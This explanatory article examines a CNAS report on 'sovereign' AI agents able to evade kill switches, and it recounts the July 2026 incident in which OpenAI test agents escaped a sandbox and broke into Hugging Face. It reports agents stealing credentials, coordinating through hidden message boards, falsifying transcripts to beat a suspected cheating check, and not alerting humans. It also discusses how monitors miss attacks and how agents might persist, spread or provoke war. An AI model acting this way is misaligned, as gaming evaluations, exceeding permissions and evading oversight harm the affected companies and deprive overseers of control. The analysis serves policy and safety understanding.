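# Sovereign AI agents and kill switches: the warning Euronews reported in November 2026

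## What Euronews reported and what the words mean

On 4 November 2026, the broadcaster Euronews published *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security*, an article by Pascale Davies about AI systems that could keep themselves running with nobody able to shut them down. According to its one-sentence summary, the next big risk from AI is agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue in the middle of a task.

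The argument comes from *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that mostly studies defence and foreign policy. Ben Hayum wrote it with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, and CNAS released it in the last week of October 2026. All three work in CNAS's technology and national security programme, where Egan is deputy director. In March 2026 they had also written *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, in response to a US government request for advice on the security of agents.

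"Loss of control" in the subtitle means a state in which people can no longer stop, limit or reverse what an AI system does. Lawmakers often use the phrase but rarely define it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) traces it through a California statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and argues that policymakers still lack a shared, concrete idea of what it refers to. The word "irreversible" makes the subtitle's claim stronger, because a loss of control can also be temporary, as when an agent misbehaves and someone turns it off.

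### How an agent runs, and who can stop it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, similarly describes agents as systems that take a high-level goal, plan how to reach it, and interact with digital services, physical equipment and other agents over long periods without human intervention.

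The *weights* of a model are the numbers that its training produced, billions of them in a large model, stored in a file. They do nothing until they are run on *compute*, meaning processors, memory and the power to run them. Fairly ordinary software then runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model its goal and a record of everything so far, and the model produces some text. If that text contains a request to open a web page, run a program or send a message, the software does it, adds the result to the record, and repeats the loop. The things the software can do on request are the agent's *tools*. Many of them require a login, so the agent also needs *access keys*, which are passwords or long strings of characters that a service accepts instead of a password. Every turn of the loop also uses processor time, which somebody has to pay for.

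A kill switch is any way for a person or authority to stop such a system. Several parties each have one for an ordinary agent, the kind a business rents from an AI company.

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it, for an ordinary hosted agent | What would put it out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by withdrawing the model | A copy of the file somewhere else |
| Compute | The owner of the machines, usually a cloud company | Copies on many owners' machines, or on machines nobody knows to check |
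| Tools | The business running the agent, or the website at the other end | Tools the agent finds or writes for itself |
| Access keys | Whoever issued them | Keys the agent steals, or gets by opening accounts of its own |
| Money | Whoever holds the account | Income and funds that the agent controls |

The first row depends heavily on the kind of model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and customers only send messages to them, so the company can cut off access. In a July 2026 paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. This in effect disabled the models for every customer. The cut could reach everyone at once because customers had no copies of the models. An open-weight model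 is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Its developer can't cut off access in this way, so for an agent built on one, the first row is missing from the start.

That makes it more important to be able to cut off compute. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that there is no single off button for AI. A company can turn off individual servers, but a strong system runs across many of them. Still, servers are physical machines that people can find and shut down. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, makes this point about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents reached the open internet, but their weights never left OpenAI's machines, so if everything else had failed, somebody could have found those machines and cut the power. CNAS itself proposed a more elaborate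 version of this in 2024, a chip that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would stop the hardware.

Axios describes a product called Agent Kill Switch, sold by MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That seems reasonable for credentials the operator manages, but it is harder to see how the promise could cover credentials an agent had taken from somebody else's system.

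The five cuts have different effects. Removing an agent's tools or keys limits what it can do, while removing its compute stops it. Cutting off its money is slower, because a cancelled card takes effect only when the provider closes the account. Stopping an ordinary agent is normally easy because only one cut has to work. To be safe from all five, an agent would need its own copy of the weights, machines that no single owner could turn off, working keys and an income for as long as it ran. Hyperdimensional notes that the agents in the Hugging Face case neither copied their weights nor tried to find replacement compute.

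A kill switch helps only if somebody notices in time that it is needed. Anthropic uses AI systems to watch its other AI systems for sabotage, and tested the monitors ten times on 40 simulated attacks. According to company figures reported by Axios, half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time. Because the attacks were designed for the test, the figures don't show how often real misbehaviour goes undetected. They do suggest that having a switch doesn't ensure that anyone will know when to press it. Another question is who has the right to press it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers are asking for kill switches while it remains unclear who would pull one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

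### Rogue, persistent and sovereign agents

A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its operator authorised, whether or not anyone can still switch it off. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) gives an everyday example. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. Nobody had told it to break into anything, but nothing in the story suggests that the man would have had trouble closing the program.

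Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but makes it harder to see what went wrong. That is a fair complaint about headlines, which tend to suggest that the machine is malicious. But “rogue” can also mean only that an agent did something its operator had not allowed, without implying anything about whether it has a mind.

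The other two terms come from the CNAS report. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post about the report written by an AI agent, gives the definitions of both. Persistent and sovereign agents both run outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed, closed-ended goal, while a sovereign agent pursues its own "open-ended, evolving survival". The report divides sovereignty into seven capabilities, some of which an agent can have without the others.

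The fitness assistant example can be extended to persistent and sovereign agents. Suppose a copy of the assistant ended up on a server that nobody could trace and kept booking the same man into the same classes long after he had cancelled his membership. That copy would be a persistent agent, and mostly a nuisance. It would become a sovereign agent if it began selling the bookings to pay for the server, rented a second server as a backup, and dropped fitness classes once something else paid better. The gym could defeat the persistent agent, which only books classes, by fixing the booking system. No equivalent fix would work on the sovereign agent, because it isn't tied to any particular task.

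The line between persistent and sovereign agents is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hyperdimensional argues that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-running objective may find it rational to protect its compute, money, keys and copies, because losing them would get in the way of the objective. A persistent agent with a goal that takes years could therefore behave much like a sovereign one for most of that time. The report distinguishes the two by the agent's ultimate goal, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to observe.

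"Outside human control" is also ambiguous. Hermes classes the incidents of summer 2026, including Hugging Face, as persistent but not sovereign. Hyperdimensional calls the Hugging Face agents rogue but "not truly sovereign", because OpenAI could still have shut them down. That also makes it doubtful that they were "persistent". The agents were outside human control if the phrase means that nobody was directing them at the time, but not if it means that nobody could have stopped them. The second meaning is the one that matters for a warning about kill switches.

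Other writers had used similar words earlier in the year for slightly different things. Dawn Song, an AI safety researcher, and her co-authors write of "self-sovereign" agents. According to Hyperdimensional, they list four conditions for such an agent. It decides for itself what to do, finds and pays for its own resources, can move its weights between infrastructure providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools as conditions change. The list does not include survival as a goal. An agent could meet all four conditions while selling honest services and breaking no law, so the newsletter treats "sovereign" and "rogue" as separate questions. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, published in February under the same main title as the CNAS report, argue that an agent becomes impossible to override because of the infrastructure it runs on, in their case decentralised networks with no central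 operator. On their account, a fairly simple agent could be sovereign if it ran on such infrastructure.

### The other meaning of "sovereign"

Most people who know the phrase "sovereign AI" probably know it as governments use it, for a country's ability to build, run and supervise AI without depending on foreigners. This sense has nothing to do with runaway software. CNAS also covers it in *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), published six months before the report on agents. The piece concerns a US programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad, and suggests that the programme's success may depend on how it handles other countries' demands for "AI sovereignty", a term it calls ill-defined. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* also finds the term ill-defined, and adds that the "sovereign AI solutions" now on sale rearrange a country's dependence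 on foreign suppliers more than they end it. Brookings (2026) goes further, arguing that no country can separate entirely from the international research, supply chains and data on which AI depends.

Both meanings concern who can turn an AI system off. A country that wants sovereign AI wants to keep that power for itself and out of foreign hands, while a sovereign agent, in the CNAS sense, is one that nobody can turn off. In a February commentary, CNAS (2026) attributed part of the appeal of sovereign AI to governments' fear that Washington might change the rules or restrict access. The suspension of Anthropic's models that summer was roughly what those governments feared.

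### "Every kill switch", and "could"

Euronews' headlines differed in what they claimed about kill switches. The English headline kept its claim that the agents could get round "every" kill switch. The first French version, Euronews' *Des agents d’IA souverains pourraient contourner tout kill switch* (2026), went up a minute after the English one and made the same claim. About an hour later, Euronews replaced it with *Agents d’IA souverains* (2026), which mentions an American report's warning of a threat to national security but not kill switches. The Spanish headline, Euronews' *Los agentes de IA "soberanos" podrían eludir mecanismos de apagado* (2026), describes agents that could evade shutdown mechanisms, without claiming that they could evade all of them.

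The word "every" is the headline's weak point, because it applies to all sovereign agents a description that the report reserves for the most developed ones. The nearest phrase that Hermes quotes from the report is "proliferation with no kill switch", which describes agents that combine a good part of the seven capabilities. Resistance to shutdown is one of the seven, but it is not one of the two that make an agent minimally sovereign. Under the report's scheme, an agent can therefore count as minimally sovereign without any particular ability to evade shutdown.

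Davies's "could", by contrast, is weaker than the report's own wording. Hermes says the most quoted sentence in the report is "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon," and takes it as an admission that the warning goes further than the evidence. That is true for the present, since Hayum, Egan and Withers do not claim that a sovereign agent exists or that anyone could build one today. But the sentence forecasts without any hedge that such agents will soon be possible, though it does not predict that one will get loose.

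## The report behind the story and its seven capabilities

Hayum, Egan and Withers open their executive summary, the start of which CNAS prints in its list of publications, with incidents reported in summer 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Containment here means a closed-off test environment that the agent is not supposed to be able to leave.

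The argument is roughly that agents have broken out and attacked real systems, but in pursuit of narrow goals, so each episode had a natural end. An attack by an agent that could keep itself running and choose new goals would have no such end. If the agent could also gather resources, multiply, work with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself, people might never be able to stop it. This outline and the list of capabilities come from the Hermes post, which an AI agent wrote partly as a joke at its own expense, so the names of the capabilities may be paraphrases.

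### The warning shots

According to Hermes, the report's evidence goes beyond the four companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described similar unsanctioned attacks, and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba reportedly had escapes too. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents stole passwords and access keys. These incidents are called "warning shots" in the executive summary.

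Other counts from the same months differ a little. On 10 August, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers, but not Google DeepMind. A month later, Techdirt counted three major incidents. The counts differ partly because of timing, and probably also because one counted companies and the other counted serious incidents. All of them include break-outs by more than one developer's models, so it is hard to blame a quirk in one company's training.

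However, the four companies' cases all came from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent is often supposed to attack something. These agents attacked the wrong things, which is alarming but is weaker evidence about agents doing other work, such as bookkeeping. In the best-known escape, OpenAI's models got out in an attempt to cheat, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*. They would have had no reason to cheat once the test was over.

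The term "warning shot" also obscures the difference between getting out and staying out, because it suggests that the next event will be the same thing on a larger scale. An agent only has to find a way out once, but to stay out it needs a machine, power and working keys every day, even after its victims have noticed. OpenAI's agents never had to manage that, because they ran on OpenAI's machines throughout.

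### The seven capabilities, one by one

The first two capabilities in the table make an agent minimally sovereign. All seven together make up what the report calls expanded sovereignty. The last column follows from how agents run and who can cut off what they need.

| Capability | What the agent would do | What this would defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Sustain its hosting | Keep its own model running on some machine | The developer's power to withdraw the model, and the machine owner's power to turn it off |
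| Change its directives | Replace the goals its operator gave it | No switch, but the agent no longer stops when its task is done |
| Acquire resources | Get money, compute and access keys | Cancelled payments and withdrawn keys |
| Grow a distributed population | Run copies of itself in many places | Any switch that covers one machine or one provider |
| Coordinate agents | Share work and information with other agents | An order that halts a single agent or session |
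| Resist shutdown | Block, dodge or undo an order to stop | Switches that depend on software the agent can reach |
| Improve itself | Become more capable, or cheaper to run | No switch directly, but defences designed for the earlier version |

**Hosting** has a technical part and an economic part. Hermes runs on a home server, survives restarts, and maintains small "watchdog" programs that start automatically. It still concludes that it lacks this capability, because a person owns the server and pays the electricity bill. That seems right. Software has been able to restart itself after a crash for decades, and this doesn't stop anyone from shutting it down. Hosting would matter if nobody willing to turn the agent off controlled the machine, and if the agent could pay the bill itself. OpenAI's agents met neither condition.

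The agent admits to **changing its directives**. In the week it wrote the post, it edited its own job description, adding a set of recovery steps to the watchdog that supervises it. If that counts, so would any agent that keeps its instructions in a file it can edit. Rewriting the instructions for a job is very different from abandoning it for another.

The list also fits the report's definition of a sovereign agent imperfectly. The report defines such an agent by its pursuit of its own survival, while this capability is the ability to change what it pursues. An agent told to keep itself running forever could pursue survival without ever changing its directives. Another agent might switch from booking fitness classes to translating poetry and do nothing to stay running. The term presumably refers to an agent that both keeps itself running and finds new things to do as circumstances change.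 A test for sovereign agents would have to look for both together, and a developer who tested only for edits to an instruction file would get many false alarms.

There is better evidence that agents can **acquire resources**, at least in the form of access. The stolen passwords and keys are one example. Techdirt reports another from the UK institute's tests, in which agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access). A convincing identity may be more useful to an agent than a stolen key, because the key's owner can withdraw it on discovering the theft, while an agent could in principle use a false identity to open new accounts until someone questioned it. Neither example shows an agent earning money or renting a computer.

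The clearest case of **coordination** is one Techdirt describes, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. On 26 May they began making some edits under an administrator's name, in one case through an account whose name looked almost identical to the real one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. The agents could evidently find a shared channel and disguise their use of it. Nothing in Techdirt's report suggests that they had made new copies of themselves, so the case is not evidence of a growing **population**. Relying on the wiki also made the agents vulnerable, because whoever runs a wiki can read it, block its users or take it offline.

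By The Philadelphia Inquirer's account, OpenAI staff succeeded in shutting down the company's escaped agents once they decided to, so the episode is not a case of **resisting shutdown**. When staff first spotted an escape, they cleaned up the compromised system, but the agents kept running. Two days later the agents broke out again without anyone noticing, and staff shut them down only after the agents had got into another AI company's network. The episode does show how late a company can act to shut agents down, which is a serious problem of its own.

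**Self-improvement** has the least support. None of the incidents Hermes lists involved an agent making itself more capable, and the best example from the blog's own agent is a better word filter in one of its scripts. Retraining a large model takes far more compute than running it, so an agent running on borrowed machines would struggle to do it. Switching to a newer open-weight model that somebody else had trained might be easier. The agent could in principle keep its goal, records and accounts, which are much of what makes it the same agent from one day to the next. For practical purposes the switch would count as improvement, and withdrawing the original model would no longer stop the agent.

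### Why "irreversible"

The important word in "proliferation with no kill switch", the phrase that Hermes quotes from the report, is "proliferation". One agent on one machine stops when the machine does, but stopping a population means removing every copy, which is much harder. Suppose there are 100 copies, and the authorities have a 99% chance of finding and removing each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they remove all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases at least one copy survives, and if it still has money and keys, it can make more. The population shrinks only while people remove copies faster than the copies multiply.

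Real copies wouldn't be independent, which could help either side. They would share flaws, so discovering one flaw might let defenders identify or disable every copy at once. They could also warn each other, so that removing the first copy made the rest harder to find. Hyperdimensional expects the second outcome. It describes swarms that mix models from different developers and spread over dozens of cloud companies, and compares their arrival to the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem. The comparison illustrates irreversibility well, because people can often get rid of an invasive species while it is confined to one pond but rarely after it has spread across a continent.

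It is less good in another respect, because large models are expensive to run. Hyperdimensional itself calls the cost of computation the only limit on self-copying that is intrinsic to AI. A small computer worm can sit unnoticed on an office PC, but a copy of a leading model needs specialised processors that draw a lot of power and that their owner could otherwise rent out. The more capable a model is of outwitting its pursuers, therefore, the harder its hardware tends to be to hide. Better small models would ease this trade-off for an agent. Until they do, "irreversible" is a more plausible description of a swarm of weaker agents than of a swarm of highly capable ones.

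In 2024, CNAS proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, which would work on any agent that needed those chips, however sovereign. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Since CNAS has itself designed a kill switch that might work on a proliferating agent, its warning about proliferation without one makes most sense as a claim about the switches now in place.

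"Irreversible" might also mean only that nobody would accept the damage that reversal would cause. Governments could in principle turn off every large data centre in the world, which would stop an agent that needed one but would also shut down hospitals' records, payment systems and other services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses milder wording even for the top level of its severity scale. At Level 5, corrective measures are ineffective and harm is occurring at scale, but "limited" options for containment remain. The institute also expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once. If so, one shutdown would still be enough in the period after an agent had found a host and before it spread. It is uncertain whether anyone would act in that period, given that OpenAI's staff cleaned up after one escape and then missed the next.

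### Whether an agent would need all seven

An agent could become very hard to stop with only a few of these capabilities. It would need hosting that no single owner could cut off, a way to pay for that hosting, and copies to replace any it lost. It would not need to change its goals or improve itself. Computer worms have shown that a simple program with one fixed purpose can spread too widely for anyone to remove completely. A persistent agent, in the report's sense, could therefore be just as hard to stop as a sovereign one.

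This loosens the connection between the report's main category, minimal sovereignty, and its main concern. The warning about kill switches is mostly about how hard an agent is to remove, and hosting and copies make removal harder. Changing directives is half of minimal sovereignty, but it doesn't help an agent survive an order to stop. It matters because an agent whose goals change is harder to predict, and people cannot plan around it.

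Some of the capabilities could also depend on where the agent runs. An agent that held its own cryptographic keys on the kind of decentralised network Hu and Rong study would not have to outwit anyone to avoid being shut down. The same model on an ordinary cloud account would be easy to turn off, so a test that measured only the model's skill would miss that advantage.

The seven capabilities are linked, so several could plausibly arrive close together. The skill that lets a model find and exploit a weakness in one system would also help it acquire keys, find machines and evade an order to stop. Money pays for copies, and copies give an agent others to coordinate with. Multiplying the odds of each capability would therefore understate the risk. With even odds for each, that calculation gives an agent less than a 1% chance of having all seven.

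However, the evidence is weakest for the capabilities that irreversibility depends on. The summer's incidents include good examples of agents stealing access and working together, but none of an agent keeping itself hosted beyond its developer's reach, multiplying there, or pursuing survival for its own sake. The Hugging Face agents did not try to copy themselves elsewhere, perhaps because they couldn't have or because nothing in their task gave them a reason to. These explanations have very different implications for the next generation of models, and the incidents alone are not enough to determine which is right.

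### Escape, release and drift

Hyperdimensional lists three ways a sovereign agent might come into being. The agent might escape while a company is training or testing it, break free from a product that customers already use, or be released by somebody on purpose. These routes require very different things of the agent.

Escape requires the most of an agent. If it runs on a closed model, it has to get a very large, guarded file out of its developer's machines or continue with a different model, and then find somewhere to run before anyone reacts. Deliberate release requires far less, because the person releasing the agent can choose an open-weight model, rent the first servers and put money in the first account. The agent then only has to maintain what it has been given. The newsletter's author reports having met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of such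 agents. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation cannot be unsafe. The anecdote names nobody, and people who announce such plans don't always carry them out, but it suggests that someone may try before any agent escapes unaided.

The report evidently treats release as a serious matter too, since by Hermes's account it calls on Congress to make "those who release sovereign agents" liable for the harm. It also recommends that leading AI companies name and test for sovereign agents in their safety frameworks, and that lawmakers require transparency and incident reports. Developers and government agencies would build isolated test sites and kill switches, and a public-private body modelled on the group that fought the Conficker computer worm would coordinate the response.

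An agent that can change its directives could also drift out of human control unnoticed, without escaping or being released. A small company might set an agent to run its online shop, with access to the shop's takings and authority to pay for the servers it runs on. If the company went bankrupt and nobody remembered to close the accounts, the agent could go on selling, and later replace the original goods with something that sold better. It would have started with legitimate access, but the people who could withdraw that access would be gone. Early on, the agent would still be easy to stop if anyone knew it was there. A criminal gang could cause a similar problem by building a hacking agent to survive police raids and then losing control of it.

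Better training would close only some of these routes. Hyperdimensional grants that alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, may make one company's agents less likely to seek independence, but adds that nobody can impose the same care on every AI company. If a single release is enough to start a population of agents, the least careful developer's precautions matter more than the average developer's, and so do the intentions of anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

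### How soon is "soon"

The report gives no date for its claim that sovereign agents "will be soon" possible if they are not already, and it does not specify what "possible" requires. The claim is much easier to accept for a minimally sovereign agent that a determined person has set up with money and a server than for an agent that gets out of a leading laboratory by itself, pays its own way and multiplies. The latter might come years later or not at all.

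Other writers made similar forecasts that year. In March, *Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Qu, Zhao, Dawn Song and colleagues (2026), called agents that pay for and extend their own operation an "emerging prospect". The newsletter Hyperdimensional goes further, saying that today's leading systems may well have the necessary capabilities already and that such agents are inevitable whatever regulators do. This agreement counts for less because the newsletter takes its list of characteristics from the paper. It also gives little argument for "inevitable" beyond the point that the same abilities make agents useful, so companies will build them anyway. That is a good reason to expect capable agents, but a weaker reason to expect that some will end up outside everyone's control, which also depends on hosting costs, monitoring and whether people act early.

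Hermes thinks every recommendation is useful now, because the summer's actual failures were small, mundane ones involving stolen credentials. The post's conclusion, "Fix the mundane and the civilisational never assembles itself," is too confident. Better password protection would make escape harder, but it would do little against someone who deliberately released an agent and paid its first bills.

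### A war between other people

The most direct national-security threat in the report's evidence is cyberattack, since the agents it describes attacked real systems. Two months earlier, Ankit Panda had raised a more extreme possibility in his newsletter about nuclear weapons. In an issue titled *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* and subtitled "Humor me for a second", he asked whether an agent that supported itself could set off a war between two nuclear-armed states (Panda, 2026).

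A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately starts between two others. In the usual notation, A and B are nuclear-armed rivals, and C starts a war between them or worsens an existing crisis because it expects to gain. C may want only a crisis, for instance to draw a powerful ally into its own dispute. Strategists have generally treated C as a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda proposes that C could be an AI agent or a group of them, and uses Qu and colleagues' definition of a self-sovereign system as one that sustains itself economically without human involvement.

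Such an agent could pay criminals or a militia to start violence on a disputed border or, during a crisis, send one government false messages that appear to come from the other. It would not need access to a nuclear weapon or the computers that control one. In the most detailed example, the agent poses online as an independent human analyst of B's missile programme. Its analysis is accurate for so long that journalists cite it and A's intelligence services quietly follow it. Then, in a crisis, the agent publishes fabricated evidence that B has moved warheads to a forward base. A's officials conclude that they have less warning time than they thought, and raise their forces' readiness.

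Panda acknowledges some of the assumptions. The example of the false analyst works only if A's intelligence services are not using equally capable AI to check what they read. Reasonably well-aligned agents should not set out to cause a nuclear war, so the danger is supposed to come from more ordinary aims, such as getting more compute or competing with rival agents. In one version, A and B are both trying to regulate advanced AI. Their rules threaten the infrastructure that C depends on, so C manufactures a crisis between A and B to distract them.

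That motive is the weakest part of the scenario. An agent running in data centres needs electricity, networks and replacement chips, and a nuclear war would probably cut off all three. The agent would have to want a crisis and misjudge how far it would escalate. Human governments have made that kind of mistake, so the idea is not absurd, but it requires an agent that is shrewd enough to manipulate two states yet carelessly risks its own existence in doing so. The agent would also need money, patience and a stable identity over years, as well as sovereignty, which no agent has yet shown.

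In one possibility Panda describes, A is deep in a crisis when it discovers an AI agent inside one of its sensitive systems and, without firm proof either way, believes that B sent it. The agent doesn't have to be trying to start a war or even be aware of the crisis. It doesn't have to be sovereign either, because an agent that got out of a company's test could just as easily be mistaken for an enemy's weapon. The Hugging Face case gives some idea of how long the confusion might last. According to AI Safety Newsletter, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI was a private company in a friendly country, and it came forward voluntarily. Two governments on the edge of war might have only hours, and a sovereign agent would have no owner to come forward.

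## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an intruder had got into its systems. The attack was already over, and nobody at OpenAI yet knew that OpenAI's own agents had carried it out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstruct what happened. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They worked from the agents' messages to each other and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. When METR describes what an agent believed or wanted, it relies on that written reasoning.

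### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". In some tasks the flaw doesn't lead to the flag, so an agent can't solve them honestly. The test's creators didn't intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

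OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards in customers' versions. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal server.

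Agents had been misusing that server for two months. In May, during training, one of them needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the server, and an OpenAI team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

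The agents then used the server so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. After the crash, OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the server, and it took the server offline and replaced it with a fresh one. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response had not understood what the message board meant. They had found a security hole and closed it, which is sensible with a human intruder, but the next batch of agents would have the same reason to look for another hole.

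### From a message board to an attack

That week OpenAI started tens of thousands of new agents, none of them carried over from the earlier runs, but it had trained the research model while the old message board was in use. On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the new server. Within three hours 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

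Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it, and an agent that submitted its flag would have received a perfect score. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Although OpenAI was not running such a check, most of what the agents did over the next few days, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past it.

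According to METR, the agents worked mainly on replacing the software in the tasks with an easier version, falsifying the transcripts, and interfering with the scoring itself. The agent that had started the board was running short of the computing budget OpenAI allowed it. It passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left, and the newcomer became the main organiser. While active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might tell the others something about the scoring. One organiser approved an experiment on condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath".

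The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other runs of the test, which could reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private files. That afternoon another agent got the servers to run its own commands, and in under 13 hours the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several. About 700 agents took part. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They found little that would help them fool the scoring.

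### Why the agents joined in

METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring, 89 were looking for solutions or for other agents' records, and 21 also mentioned helping their peers. These counts are rough. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, search and classify them, and did not have time to check the results in detail. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they say they aren't confident they would have.

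The finding that the agents knew they were going beyond their task is better supported, because METR quotes their reasoning. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised an upload as malicious and decided to stay away from it. A third, which had access to a hacked email account, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for permission and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Objections like these seldom changed what the agents did. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

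That is a poor sign for any safety plan that relies on agents to report one another. Most of these agents treated the message board as the authority to consult. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to unapproved channels.

### How it ended

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important organisers. METR doesn't know why, so the most effective shutdown of the episode may have been an accident. METR suspects that an outside process killed the agents, because they had not been discussing so many budgets running out at once.

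Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July by cancelling their keys. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock them out of a customer's sandbox that they had been using as a relay. The agents did little to resist. One interpreted the error messages as a sign that the server was busy and waited, and another posted on the board that a stolen key no longer worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

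OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm because agents in later test runs had broken into the company's own research computers. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

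OpenAI then stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 stores that agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. Staff later found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. Although OpenAI controlled the machines and had trained the models, it took nine days from the first shutdowns to the last. The search would be much harder if the copies were on strangers' machines.

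### The score on seven capabilities

The seven capabilities in the CNAS report give a way to judge how close the agents came to sovereignty.

| Capability | What the agents did | Did they show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sustain its hosting | Ran on OpenAI's machines throughout | No |
| Change its directives | Took orders from each other and sometimes gave up their own task, but kept trying to beat the test | In part |
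| Acquire resources | Took keys, storage and the use of other people's machines, but no money | Yes, except money |
| Grow a distributed population | Recruited agents that OpenAI had already started | No |
| Coordinate agents | Divided work among hundreds of agents, with mailboxes, vetoes and signed messages | Yes |
| Resist shutdown | Dodged automatic security checks and left behind keys that later agents used | Barely |
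| Improve itself | Built better shared tools, but did not alter the model | No |

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, judged that the agents were rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware and they made no attempt to survive. METR's account supports his view and, if anything, strengthens it, since some agents knowingly risked ending their own runs early. The agents did control machines at Hugging Face and in the sandbox at Modal, but they used these to run commands and pass on data while the models kept running at OpenAI.

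The break-in to OpenAI's computers complicates Ball's point a little. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of the system that ran OpenAI's tests. Somebody could still have cut the power, but agents with that much control might be able to interfere with the monitoring that people would rely on to know when to do so. An agent that controls its developer's machines also has less need to leave them. OpenAI has not reported that these agents tried to hide from its staff or keep themselves running. METR's investigation only covered events up to 13 July, before the agents gained this control.

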